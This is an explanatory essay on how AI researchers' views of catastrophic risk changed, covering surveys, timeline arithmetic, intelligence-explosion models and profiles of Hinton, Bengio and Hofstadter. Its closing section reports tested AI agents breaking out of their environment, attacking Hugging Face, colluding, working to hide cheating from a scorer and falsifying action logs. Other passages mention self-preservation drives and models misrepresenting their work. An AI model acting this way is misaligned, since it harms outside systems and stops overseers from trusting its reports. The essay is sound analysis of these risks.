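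Most laboratory researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several expected fundamental obstacles. Only two people clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but a larger group, mostly academics, worried little about it.

The participants offered several explanations for the divide. A former laboratory researcher said that people in the laboratories had repeatedly heard why progress would stop and then watched those arguments fail. Laboratory staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, while a doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some pointed out that strong believers in AI leave universities for the laboratories. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

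These answers fit the certainty trough badly, because the people nearest the work were more confident about where it was heading. This may be because nobody had yet built a system that could do AI research by itself, so nobody had learned its faults by making it. On this subject, laboratory researchers may have been in the same position as MacKenzie's officials, who were committed to a programme but had to take its results partly on trust.

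The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers because of how Field and colleagues recruited participants. They invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on subjects such as self-improving AI. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional contacts. The contrast between laboratory and university researchers is more informative than the total, though the two groups had only seven and nine people.

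### Whether knowing the arguments causes worry

A researcher can work closely with AI and still know little about the theories of how it could go wrong. In Field's earlier survey, 78 percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Someone could agree with that without worrying much. In the same survey, 43 percent thought that catastrophic risks were generally overstated, so some people must have agreed with both.

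Field also asked how well respondents knew the term instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to adopt some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 percent had heard of the term, but the detailed results show that this was the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had at most heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

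People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

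Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. But worried people may also be more inclined to read about the danger. Safety researchers are likely to be both knowledgeable and worried, so even the few in the sample could produce much of the correlation. Grace and colleagues also found that researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else, which is another reason to doubt that reading is the main cause.

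Field's survey included a small experiment on this question. Respondents rated the statements, read a short text assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

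About thirty people or fewer read each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which is a poor substitute for years of following a debate. The result is evidence against the idea that one good argument converts sceptical researchers, but it can't show whether following the debate for years makes people worried or whether people who are already worried are more likely to follow it.

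The most concerned respondents were more familiar with the safety literature but slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. A survey that counts both kinds of knowledge as "expertise" would obscure this difference.

### The claim about senior staff

Surveys have not compared how worried senior and junior staff are inside frontier laboratories, but Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), has. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He was writing in a personal capacity about AI developers in general, and he gave no figures.

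The claim therefore rests on what Marks has seen and heard. Marks leads a team at Anthropic and has good access to senior colleagues, but as a safety researcher probably hears most from people who want to talk about safety. Coxon gives a similar account in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), saying that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the July 2026 employee statement on pacing AI.

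This evidence shows that some senior people are very worried, but not that junior people are less worried. Comparing the two groups would require knowing what share of each rank signed the statement, and many of the signatures were anonymous. Seniority is also hard to define. Coxon had spent three years training models, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

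If Marks is right, one reason may be that senior staff see more of the unreleased models and internal test results. Another may be that they joined when the companies were smaller and attracted people who already worried about AI. In that case, they would be more worried even if nothing they had learned since had alarmed them. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is concerned that new hires don't come for the company's mission.

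Money could also affect what senior people say. Axios describes critics who suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. Senior employees with large shareholdings would gain most from that. This motive explains public warnings better than it explains private fear, which does not raise a company's valuation.

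An anonymous survey of all staff at several laboratories could separate these explanations. Everyone would estimate the same conditional risk and report their rank, the year they joined, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and which unreleased models they can use. If senior and junior people who joined in the same year were equally worried, when they joined would explain the pattern. If junior staff who used the newest models were as worried as their managers, access would be the better explanation. Repeating the survey each year, and including people who had left, would show whether individuals become more worried as they are promoted.

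### How a group can change when its members do not

A group's average worry can rise without anyone changing their mind, because people move between groups. Suppose three researchers at a laboratory each estimate the chance of catastrophe from AI. If the least worried of them leaves for a university, the laboratory's average estimate rises.

| | Laboratory estimates | Laboratory average | University estimates | University average |
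|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 1%, 3%, 5% | 3% |
| After the move | 20%, 30% | 25% | 1%, 3%, 5%, 10% | 4.75% |

Both averages go up, although none of the six people has changed their view and their combined average is still 11.5 percent. A pollster who surveyed the two institutions before and after would report rising worry at both.

Resignations over safety have the opposite effect on the average estimate among the staff who remain. If the researcher who estimated 30 percent had left the field instead, the laboratory's average would have fallen from 20 to 15 percent. A laboratory's staff could therefore appear less worried because the most worried people had left.

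Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. If senior people do worry more, this shift alone would tend to raise the average level of worry at Anthropic.

Researchers also choose where to work and what to work on. Axios notes that Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals, which makes it a natural choice for a worried person who wants to work on frontier models. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said publicly in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. His closeness to the technology may have contributed to that estimate, but someone who chose a safety career at a laboratory known for caution was probably already more worried than most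 researchers.

Surveys add another selection effect, because people choose whether to answer. Field points out that people already interested in AI safety may have been more willing than sceptics to take part in his survey.

A survey's results can depend more on who is asked than on anything else. In February 2026, 59 people at the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The lowest was 5 percent, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

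The fivefold difference seems much more likely to come from who was invited to the summit than from the wording of the questions. The organisers had invited people who work on existential risk, and most people enter that field because they already think the risk is high. The questions also differed, in that the summit question had a deadline and covered all causes of extinction, while the researchers estimated only the risk from AI.

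Technical expertise doesn't explain the ranking either. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave even higher estimates than the safety leaders, though presumably few of its members were closer to building AI than the researchers were.

Within the summit group, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, though the correlation was weak, at −0.25. The 2100 deadline can't explain much of this, because all 59 people thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2045, which would leave more than half a century for a catastrophe to happen.

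## How a shorter timeline raises the estimated risk

Expected arrival dates matter much more when the deadline is nearer than 2100. Risk within a horizon is the product of two numbers:

risk within the horizon = chance that advanced AI arrives in time × conditional risk

As with Ana's answers earlier, this treats any catastrophe as coming soon after the AI does.

### Risk by a date

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that HLMI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives, so that the arrival time follows what mathematicians call an exponential distribution. If the median is m years, the chance that HLMI is still missing halves every m years. Therefore:

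chance of arrival within t years = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 45 years away in 2016 and 24 years away in 2023. Assuming a constant annual chance of arrival, a median of 45 years gives a 37 percent chance of HLMI within thirty years (1 − 2^(−30/45)), and a median of 24 years gives 58 percent. If the risk given HLMI's arrival stays at 5 percent, the overall risk within thirty years rises from about 1.9 to 2.9 percent, an increase of more than half that comes entirely from the shorter timeline.

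The curve is crude, but for 2023 it gives an 11 percent chance of HLMI within four years, close to the researchers' own estimate of 10 percent.

The effect depends on the deadline:

| Horizon | Risk if the median is 45 years | Risk if the median is 24 years | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.7% | 1.3% | 76% |
| 30 years | 1.9% | 2.9% | 57% |
| 100 years | 3.9% | 4.7% | 20% |
| No deadline | 5% | 5% | none |

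The bottom row corresponds to AI Impacts' conditional question, which sets no deadline. Someone who has always thought HLMI carries a 5 percent risk should give the same answer in every round of the survey. She may still feel in more danger if she cares most about her own lifetime or her children's.

The flat survey median is therefore compatible with growing fear, though it isn't evidence of it. A question with a deadline would be a better test if the deadline were short. This large change in timelines would raise the estimated risk by only a fifth on the hundred-year version that some respondents answered in 2023.

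A shorter timeline alone can't raise the estimated risk above the conditional risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if HLMI arrives. A researcher who puts that chance at 5 percent would put the total risk at 5 percent even if HLMI were certain to arrive tomorrow. If she now puts the risk within a decade at 10 percent, she has also raised her estimate of the conditional risk.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, puts the risk of AI takeover next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also sees a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Assuming both figures refer to the same period and the same kind of AI, his 10 percent estimate combines a 1 in 3 chance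 that such AI arrives with a risk of about 30 percent that it takes over if it does.

Under the same formula, the 2023 survey medians imply a risk of about 0.14 percent in a single year. Christiano's figure is about seventy times higher. His shorter timeline accounts for a factor of about twelve, and his higher conditional risk for a factor of six. Most of the gap seems to come from timing, though the comparison is rough because a takeover by superintelligence isn't the same event as an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI.

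AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that this will happen before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. If they agreed on how dangerous such an explosion would be, Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk by that date would be at least two and a half times Erdil's. They don't fully agree on the danger, because they also differ over how well future AI systems would treat people.

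In practice, people seldom shorten their timelines without also learning something else. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in November 2026 that he had come to think transformative events might be months away instead of years. But Häggström (2026), *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also relays Christiano's warnings about rogue AI agents and the laboratories' weak cybersecurity. Those warnings are reasons to raise the conditional risk, so the shorter timeline alone can't explain his alarm.

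### Less time to prepare

Conditional risk may itself depend on when AI arrives. Safety researchers need time to find methods that work, and governments need time to write and enforce rules. If AI arrives sooner, both will have done less of this work.

A simple formula can represent this. Let T be the number of years before advanced AI arrives, q0 the conditional risk if it arrived today, and qf the risk that would remain after unlimited preparation:

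q(T) = qf + (q0 − qf) × e^(−T/k)

The constant k, in years, measures how slowly preparation reduces risk. After k years, people have removed about 63 percent of the risk that preparation can remove. Suppose, again for illustration, that q0 is 10 percent, qf is 2 percent and k is 20 years. Then conditional risk is 10 percent if AI arrives now, 4.9 percent if it arrives in 20 years and 2.4 percent if it arrives in 60.

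Nobody knows the arrival date, so the next step is to average over all of them. In the exponential distribution, the yearly rate of arrival is λ = ln 2/m, which is 0.0154 for a median of 45 years and 0.0289 for a median of 24. The probability density of arrival at time T is λe^(−λT). Multiplying this by e^(−T/k) and integrating from zero to infinity gives λ/(λ + 1/k), so:

average conditional risk = qf + (q0 − qf) × λ/(λ + 1/k)

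For a median of 45 years, the fraction is 0.0154/0.0654, or 0.236, so the average risk is 2 + 8 × 0.236, or about 3.9 percent. For a median of 24 years, the fraction is 0.366 and the average risk is about 4.9 percent. In this calculation, an earlier date makes AI more dangerous even without a deadline.

How much more depends on k:

| Years for preparation to remove 63% of the removable risk (k) | Average risk, median 45 years | Average risk, median 24 years | Rise in percentage points |
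|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| 200 | 8.0% | 8.8% | 0.8 |

Losing two decades raises the risk most when safety research takes several decades to work. If it takes only a few years, people will probably finish most of it before either the earlier or the later date, and if it takes centuries, they will barely have started by either one.

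Both effects apply within a fixed horizon. With k at 20 years, the risk over the next thirty years rises from 2.4 to 3.8 percent. The 2.4 percent figure is higher than the 37 percent chance of arrival multiplied by the average risk of 3.9 percent, because arrivals within thirty years are the early ones, which follow the least preparation.

The preparation argument implies that answers to the conditional question should have risen, but only slightly. Between 2022 and 2023, when the median moved from 37 to 24 years away, the formula gives an increase of only three-quarters of a point. The surveys could easily miss a rise that small because people write round numbers, so the argument may fit them better than it first appears.

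The longer comparison also has to allow for work already done. If preparation went at the assumed pace, the risk from AI arriving immediately fell from 10 percent in 2016 to 7.6 percent in 2023. From that starting point, the average conditional risk in 2023 is 4.1 percent, hardly above the 3.9 percent of 2016. People lose preparation they were counting on when the forecast date moves earlier, but not when a goal gets closer only because time has passed, since they have used that time to prepare.

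Some forecasts made in 2026 had very short timelines. Lermen (2026) reports that in May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that AI research would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. On the exponential curve, that corresponds to a median of about two years. If AI as dangerous as HLMI followed immediately, the average conditional risk in the example would be 9 percent, close to the 10 percent for no preparation.

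The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, makes the argument without the formula. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group's forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose this system. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to align such a system in time.

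The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they have moved too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but adds that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it that year. He also distinguishes the date when a system exists from the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. Preparation has to be finished by the point of no return, which could come before any visible takeover.

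### Why nearer could be safer

The formula gives early and late years of preparation equal weight. This is the argument's weakest assumption, because safety researchers can do far more once they know what kind of machine they have to make safe.

In 2016, researchers did not know how AGI would be built. One plausible route was to train agents from scratch to win games, and those agents would have known little about what people value. Large language models start with much of that knowledge because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers can also test proposed safety methods on them, whereas earlier researchers had to reason about hypothetical systems. On this view, conditional risk should fall as AGI gets closer, because researchers can replace vague fears with specific faults that engineers can fix.

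Learning more about AI systems doesn't always reassure researchers, though. A model that knows what people value may still not act on it in a new situation, which is the problem of generalisation that Pachocki describes. Researchers can also learn from real systems that a method they relied on doesn't work.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, distinguished the timeline to AGI from the takeoff, the speed at which the first AGI leads to much more powerful systems. He thought the safest combination was a short timeline with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment, and he thought a short timeline made a slow takeoff more likely.

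Part of Altman's reason was "compute overhang", a stock of computer chips that developers could suddenly put to much better use. If companies delay AGI for ten years while chip factories keep working, whoever finds the missing method can run it at once on a vast amount of hardware, and AI may improve suddenly. If AGI comes early, chips are scarcer and progress should be more gradual. Altman also thought coordination would be easier on a short timeline, and it is easier to get agreement among a few leading companies than among many.

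His argument amounts to accepting less time before takeoff in exchange for more time during it. Suppose one path to superintelligence has ten years of ordinary research followed by one year with systems close to AGI, while another has four years followed by three. If a year with the advanced systems is worth five ordinary years of safety work, the first path provides the equivalent of 15 ordinary years and the second 19. The earlier formula puts conditional risk at 5.8 percent on the eleven-year path and 5.1 percent on the seven-year path. The shorter path is safer as long as a year with advanced systems is worth more than three ordinary ones.

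That trade works only if arriving early makes takeoff slower. Companies can choose to hurry, but the speed of takeoff depends partly on facts about the technology that they don't control. They are also buying hardware very fast, so the scarcity of chips that was supposed to keep takeoff gradual may not last. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that frontier companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the US economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

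Coordination could also fail during takeoff. According to Patel, Christiano argues that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and that American laboratories could not then slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their secrets.

### The warning of September 2026

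A more direct challenge to Altman's argument is that AI systems may soon do the research themselves. Chan and colleagues published a warning about this on 28 September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI who had warned about its dangers for years, as well as Clark and Pachocki, who is Altman's chief scientist. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

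They use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of progress into months or less. They think recursive self-improvement could cause one through software alone, because a company can put better systems to work on research almost immediately, without waiting for a new chip factory. One leading company already has chips that could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, so what Altman calls the overhang already exists.

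Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality, A, as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour, A is the level of software, λ is how strongly progress responds to more labour, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, E is assumed to be proportional to A, because better software provides more or better researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is greater than β.

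They take λ as 1.40 and β as 1.01, based on historical data. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of advances at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The calculation is fragile. It uses average figures from three subfields of AI, and in two of them the 90 percent range includes values at which progress would slow. The data come from years in which computing power also grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware. The calculation also leaves out limits on computing power and training data. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, a software-driven explosion may be impossible. Tasks that are hard to automate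 and training runs that last months could also slow progress.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge these frictions and say that automation has not yet sped up research enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. Anthropic reported that AI did 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

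If the explosion did happen, calendar time would be a poor measure of preparation. Suppose that testing a new model thoroughly takes three months. If progress were ten times faster than it is today, the frontier would advance during those three months as far as it now does in two and a half years.

Safety work could speed up too. In the preparation formula, dividing both T and k by ten leaves the risk unchanged, so the risk rises when safety work speeds up less than capabilities work. Chan and colleagues expect this difference to vary by field. Cyberattacks and cyberdefences are both largely digital and might keep pace with each other. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

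The evidence on whether AI will make alignment easier is mixed. AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one safety research problem. But they also sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and nobody has a reliable way to use AI to oversee AI. As people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to notice problems, and a misaligned system could corrupt the development of its successors.

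CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts disagree about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. It warned that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. It also warned that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

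Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before it is known whether limited computing power would hold back an intelligence explosion. They propose that companies report how much of their research AI does and how quickly the AI is improving, and that governments develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Much of the evidence about the computing limit exists only inside the companies, so outsiders can't yet estimate how much time they have.

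## How new capabilities and incidents changed researchers' minds

Researchers who explain why they became alarmed about AI seldom cite a forecast alone. Some say powerful AI is coming sooner than they expected. Others say they misunderstood how machine intelligence works, for example by assuming that computers would have to imitate the brain more closely before they could rival it. Others point to AI systems misbehaving in ways that people had once only predicted. An earlier arrival date raises the risk of harm by a given year, while misbehaviour is a reason to raise estimates of the risk if powerful AI is built, whenever that happens. A new understanding of how AI works can raise either estimate.

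### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton helped develop neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections. He was gloomy about AI long before he became known for warning about it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article from November 2015, Raffi Khatchadourian recounts a conversation between Hinton and the philosopher Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London. Hinton expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He also told Khatchadourian that, except for babies controlling their mothers, less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

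In 2015, Hinton already doubted that people could control AI smarter than themselves, but he thought it was at least 55 years away. In May 2023, he left Google and told the New York Times that he used to think such AI was 30 to 50 years off, or even longer, but no longer thought so. A few days later he put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. In *A profile and interview of Geoffrey Hinton*, he told Heaven that "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

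Hinton's reasons were partly technical. He had assumed that neural networks would improve as they became more like brains. In his last years at Google, he studied how to run them on cheap, low-power hardware in which every chip behaves slightly differently. A network trained on such a chip depends on that chip's quirks, so its knowledge is lost when the chip fails, as a person's is lost at death. This work made him appreciate the advantages of ordinary digital computers.

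Digital copies of a network are identical, so they can pool what they learn. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies, each on different data. Each copy calculates how its connection strengths, or weights, should change to reduce its errors. The developer averages these changes and applies the result to all the copies, so every copy learns from all the data. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to put what they know into words, and a sentence carries far less information than a trillion weights.

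Hinton also noted that the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and the largest language models of 2023 had perhaps one trillion, yet those models could recall many more facts than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation, the procedure for calculating changes to a model's weights, might be a better way to learn than whatever the brain does.

That comparison leaves out how much text the models were trained on. It was far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the brain may still be better at learning from a few examples. Pooling was also familiar, because engineers had been training networks on many machines at once for over a decade, but the resulting systems' level of performance was new. One of Google's systems could explain why a joke was funny, which Hinton had long regarded as a test of real understanding. This ability made him take the old facts about copying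 more seriously.

In 2023, Hinton changed his mind about timing and about how intelligence works, but much less about whether people could stay in control. His later proposals return to the exception he gave in 2015. Zhao (2025) reports that he proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI, strong enough that a system able to rewrite its own code would choose to keep them, as most mothers would.

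By 2026 Hinton was also pointing to how AI systems behave. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he warns that systems concerned mainly with achieving a given goal may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. In an interview on 6 October, summarised by the Chinese outlet Huxiu in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said there may be only one or two years left to prepare rules and safety tests, and that he had seen systems cross the boundaries set for them in search of another route to a goal. He wants companies to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must.

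In the same interview, Hinton said that AI development will not and should not stop, because AI is too valuable in science, medicine and education. He uses it for his own research. In a few minutes, a GPT model designed and ran experiments on an algorithm he had thought of thirty years earlier, work that would once have taken him a week. He has also said that people might have been better off never developing AI, according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'*, which is compatible with thinking it is now too late to give AI up, or that it is too valuable to lose.

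His warnings have remained as strong since. He told the Guardian that people are creating "alien beings" and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). In November, he warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview with Kennedy (2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

### Yoshua Bengio

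Bengio says motivated reasoning kept him from worrying earlier. In October 2026 he published an open letter, Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. He writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that the field was building something unsafe, because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would find a solution in time.

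ChatGPT made Yoshua Bengio realise that the field was much further along than he had assumed, and that nobody knew how to control the systems it was heading towards. He found it unbearable to leave his children's and grandchildren's future to chance, so he decided to devote his career to reducing the risk.

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it could come within a few years or a couple of decades. In August he published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about how hard it is to accept that work one believed was good for humanity may be dangerous.

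A shorter timeline explains only part of this change. ChatGPT's release did not strengthen the arguments Bengio had played down, but he could no longer put off thinking about them. This suggests that getting closer to a goal can also raise worry by making it harder for researchers to leave disturbing arguments unexamined. If so, Bengio's earlier calm was poor evidence that the risk was low. The same may not be true of other calm researchers, since the AI Impacts respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave the same median risk as those who had not.

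In 2026 Bengio's case rests more on how AI systems act. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, he tries to explain that year's incidents by how developers train models. A model first learns to imitate human writing, most of it by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then makes behavior that earns a high score more likely. A system trained this way behaves as if it were searching for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and larger models trained for longer search more effectively.

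Bengio argues that instrumental convergence would lead such a system to try to stay switched on and gain control, even if nobody gave it those goals. Agents whose goals overlap also have a reason to communicate and cooperate. He offers these explanations as hypotheses. If they are right, misbehaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers train them differently.

That month he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms, as RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports. His message was much the same in late November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Yet in his October letter he also says he has never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, is pursuing that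 path with more than $200 million committed by Canada and Germany. In the letter he both looks back and recruits, asking frontier company staff to leave and join efforts like LawZero.

### Douglas Hofstadter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997.

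In June 2022 Hofstadter wrote in The Economist about putting nonsense questions to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. One question was when the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered with a date. He concluded that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. A year later, in an interview for the Game Thinking podcast, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought machines that rivalled people were too far off to worry about, but now he feared that humanity would soon be "left in the dust".

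The two statements were made only a year apart and concern the same kind of system, so they are good evidence that Hofstadter changed his mind. He revised his view of how thinking works as well as how soon machines would do it. He had believed that thought requires loops, in which a mind reflects on its own activity. Language models pass signals through their layers in one direction for each word they produce, and he said he would never have expected deep thinking to come from that.

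Douglas Hofstadter's fear of AI began before 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), his former student Melanie Mitchell describes him telling a room of Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him. He mainly dreaded finding out that a few simple tricks could reproduce music, humour and creativity, which would make the human mind seem shallower than he had believed. He was less afraid that machines would kill people, so a survey question about extinction would miss most of his fear. His public statements in 2022 and 2023 came before AI agents began causing incidents, so they can't show whether misbehaviour would have alarmed him further.

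### Being surprised again and again

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter each describe one large shock, while some employees of frontier companies describe a series of smaller ones. Of the 1,171 people who had signed the July 2026 statement, 76 added personal comments to *Pacing the Frontier*. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that she had worked in AI for a decade and that progress kept surprising her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI systems can do and still found the recent pace "a shock".

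Repeated surprise in the same direction suggests that a person's forecasts are biased. Suppose a researcher names, for each of several tests, the date by which she thinks an AI system has an even chance of passing. If her forecasts are unbiased, systems will pass about half of the tests before those dates. If the tests are also independent, the chance that systems pass five in a row early is 1 in 32. After such a run, she should make her next forecast earlier by more than the latest result alone would justify.

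The calculation somewhat overstates the evidence. One improvement often leads to success on several tests, so five early results may amount to one or two surprises. People also remember breakthroughs that came early better than ones that failed to arrive. And anyone disappointed by progress would have had less reason to sign a statement about slowing it down. Before ChatGPT, researchers often expected progress too soon. In 2022, they expected most of the tasks AI Impacts had asked about in 2016 to take longer than the earlier respondents had predicted.

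Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that in four years the public had gone from its first experience of AI that understood language to AI performing "superhuman feats of software engineering". On its own, this is a reason to expect further progress, but not evidence of danger. Most of the commenters connect it to danger by arguing that companies and governments can't adapt as quickly, so their surprise is mainly evidence about timing.

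### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that companies were testing took unauthorised actions against outside organisations. Researchers had predicted for years that AI systems might escape restrictions to reach a goal, but most examples had come from contrived experiments.

| Made public | Who was testing | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Agents left a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Two-week pause in some training |
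| 30 July | A testing partner of Anthropic | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents | Pauses in testing and, for several weeks, in higher-risk training |
| 4 August | The UK government's AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet | Anthropic's pauses covered this incident too |

Anthropic found its July incidents by searching more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). These cases are harder to interpret than the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no access. One fictional target shared its name with a real website.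 Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards against cyberattacks to measure what the models could do.

Anthropic still thinks the models were partly at fault. When the models saw evidence that the systems were real, they may have interpreted it to fit their belief that they were in a simulation. They were also willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is the fullest account of how an incident changed a researcher's mind. Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. She lists five things she had been wrong about when she started investigating.

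She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. Instead, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. She had also thought they were looking for the answers to their test questions, but they already had a way to get those. Most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could keep it from detecting their cheating.

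Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others learn something, which Cotra also had not expected. She had not expected serious attempts to falsify the records of their actions either. About 7 percent of the records she studied contained small, fairly obvious trials of such falsification. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but people would have read the same records.

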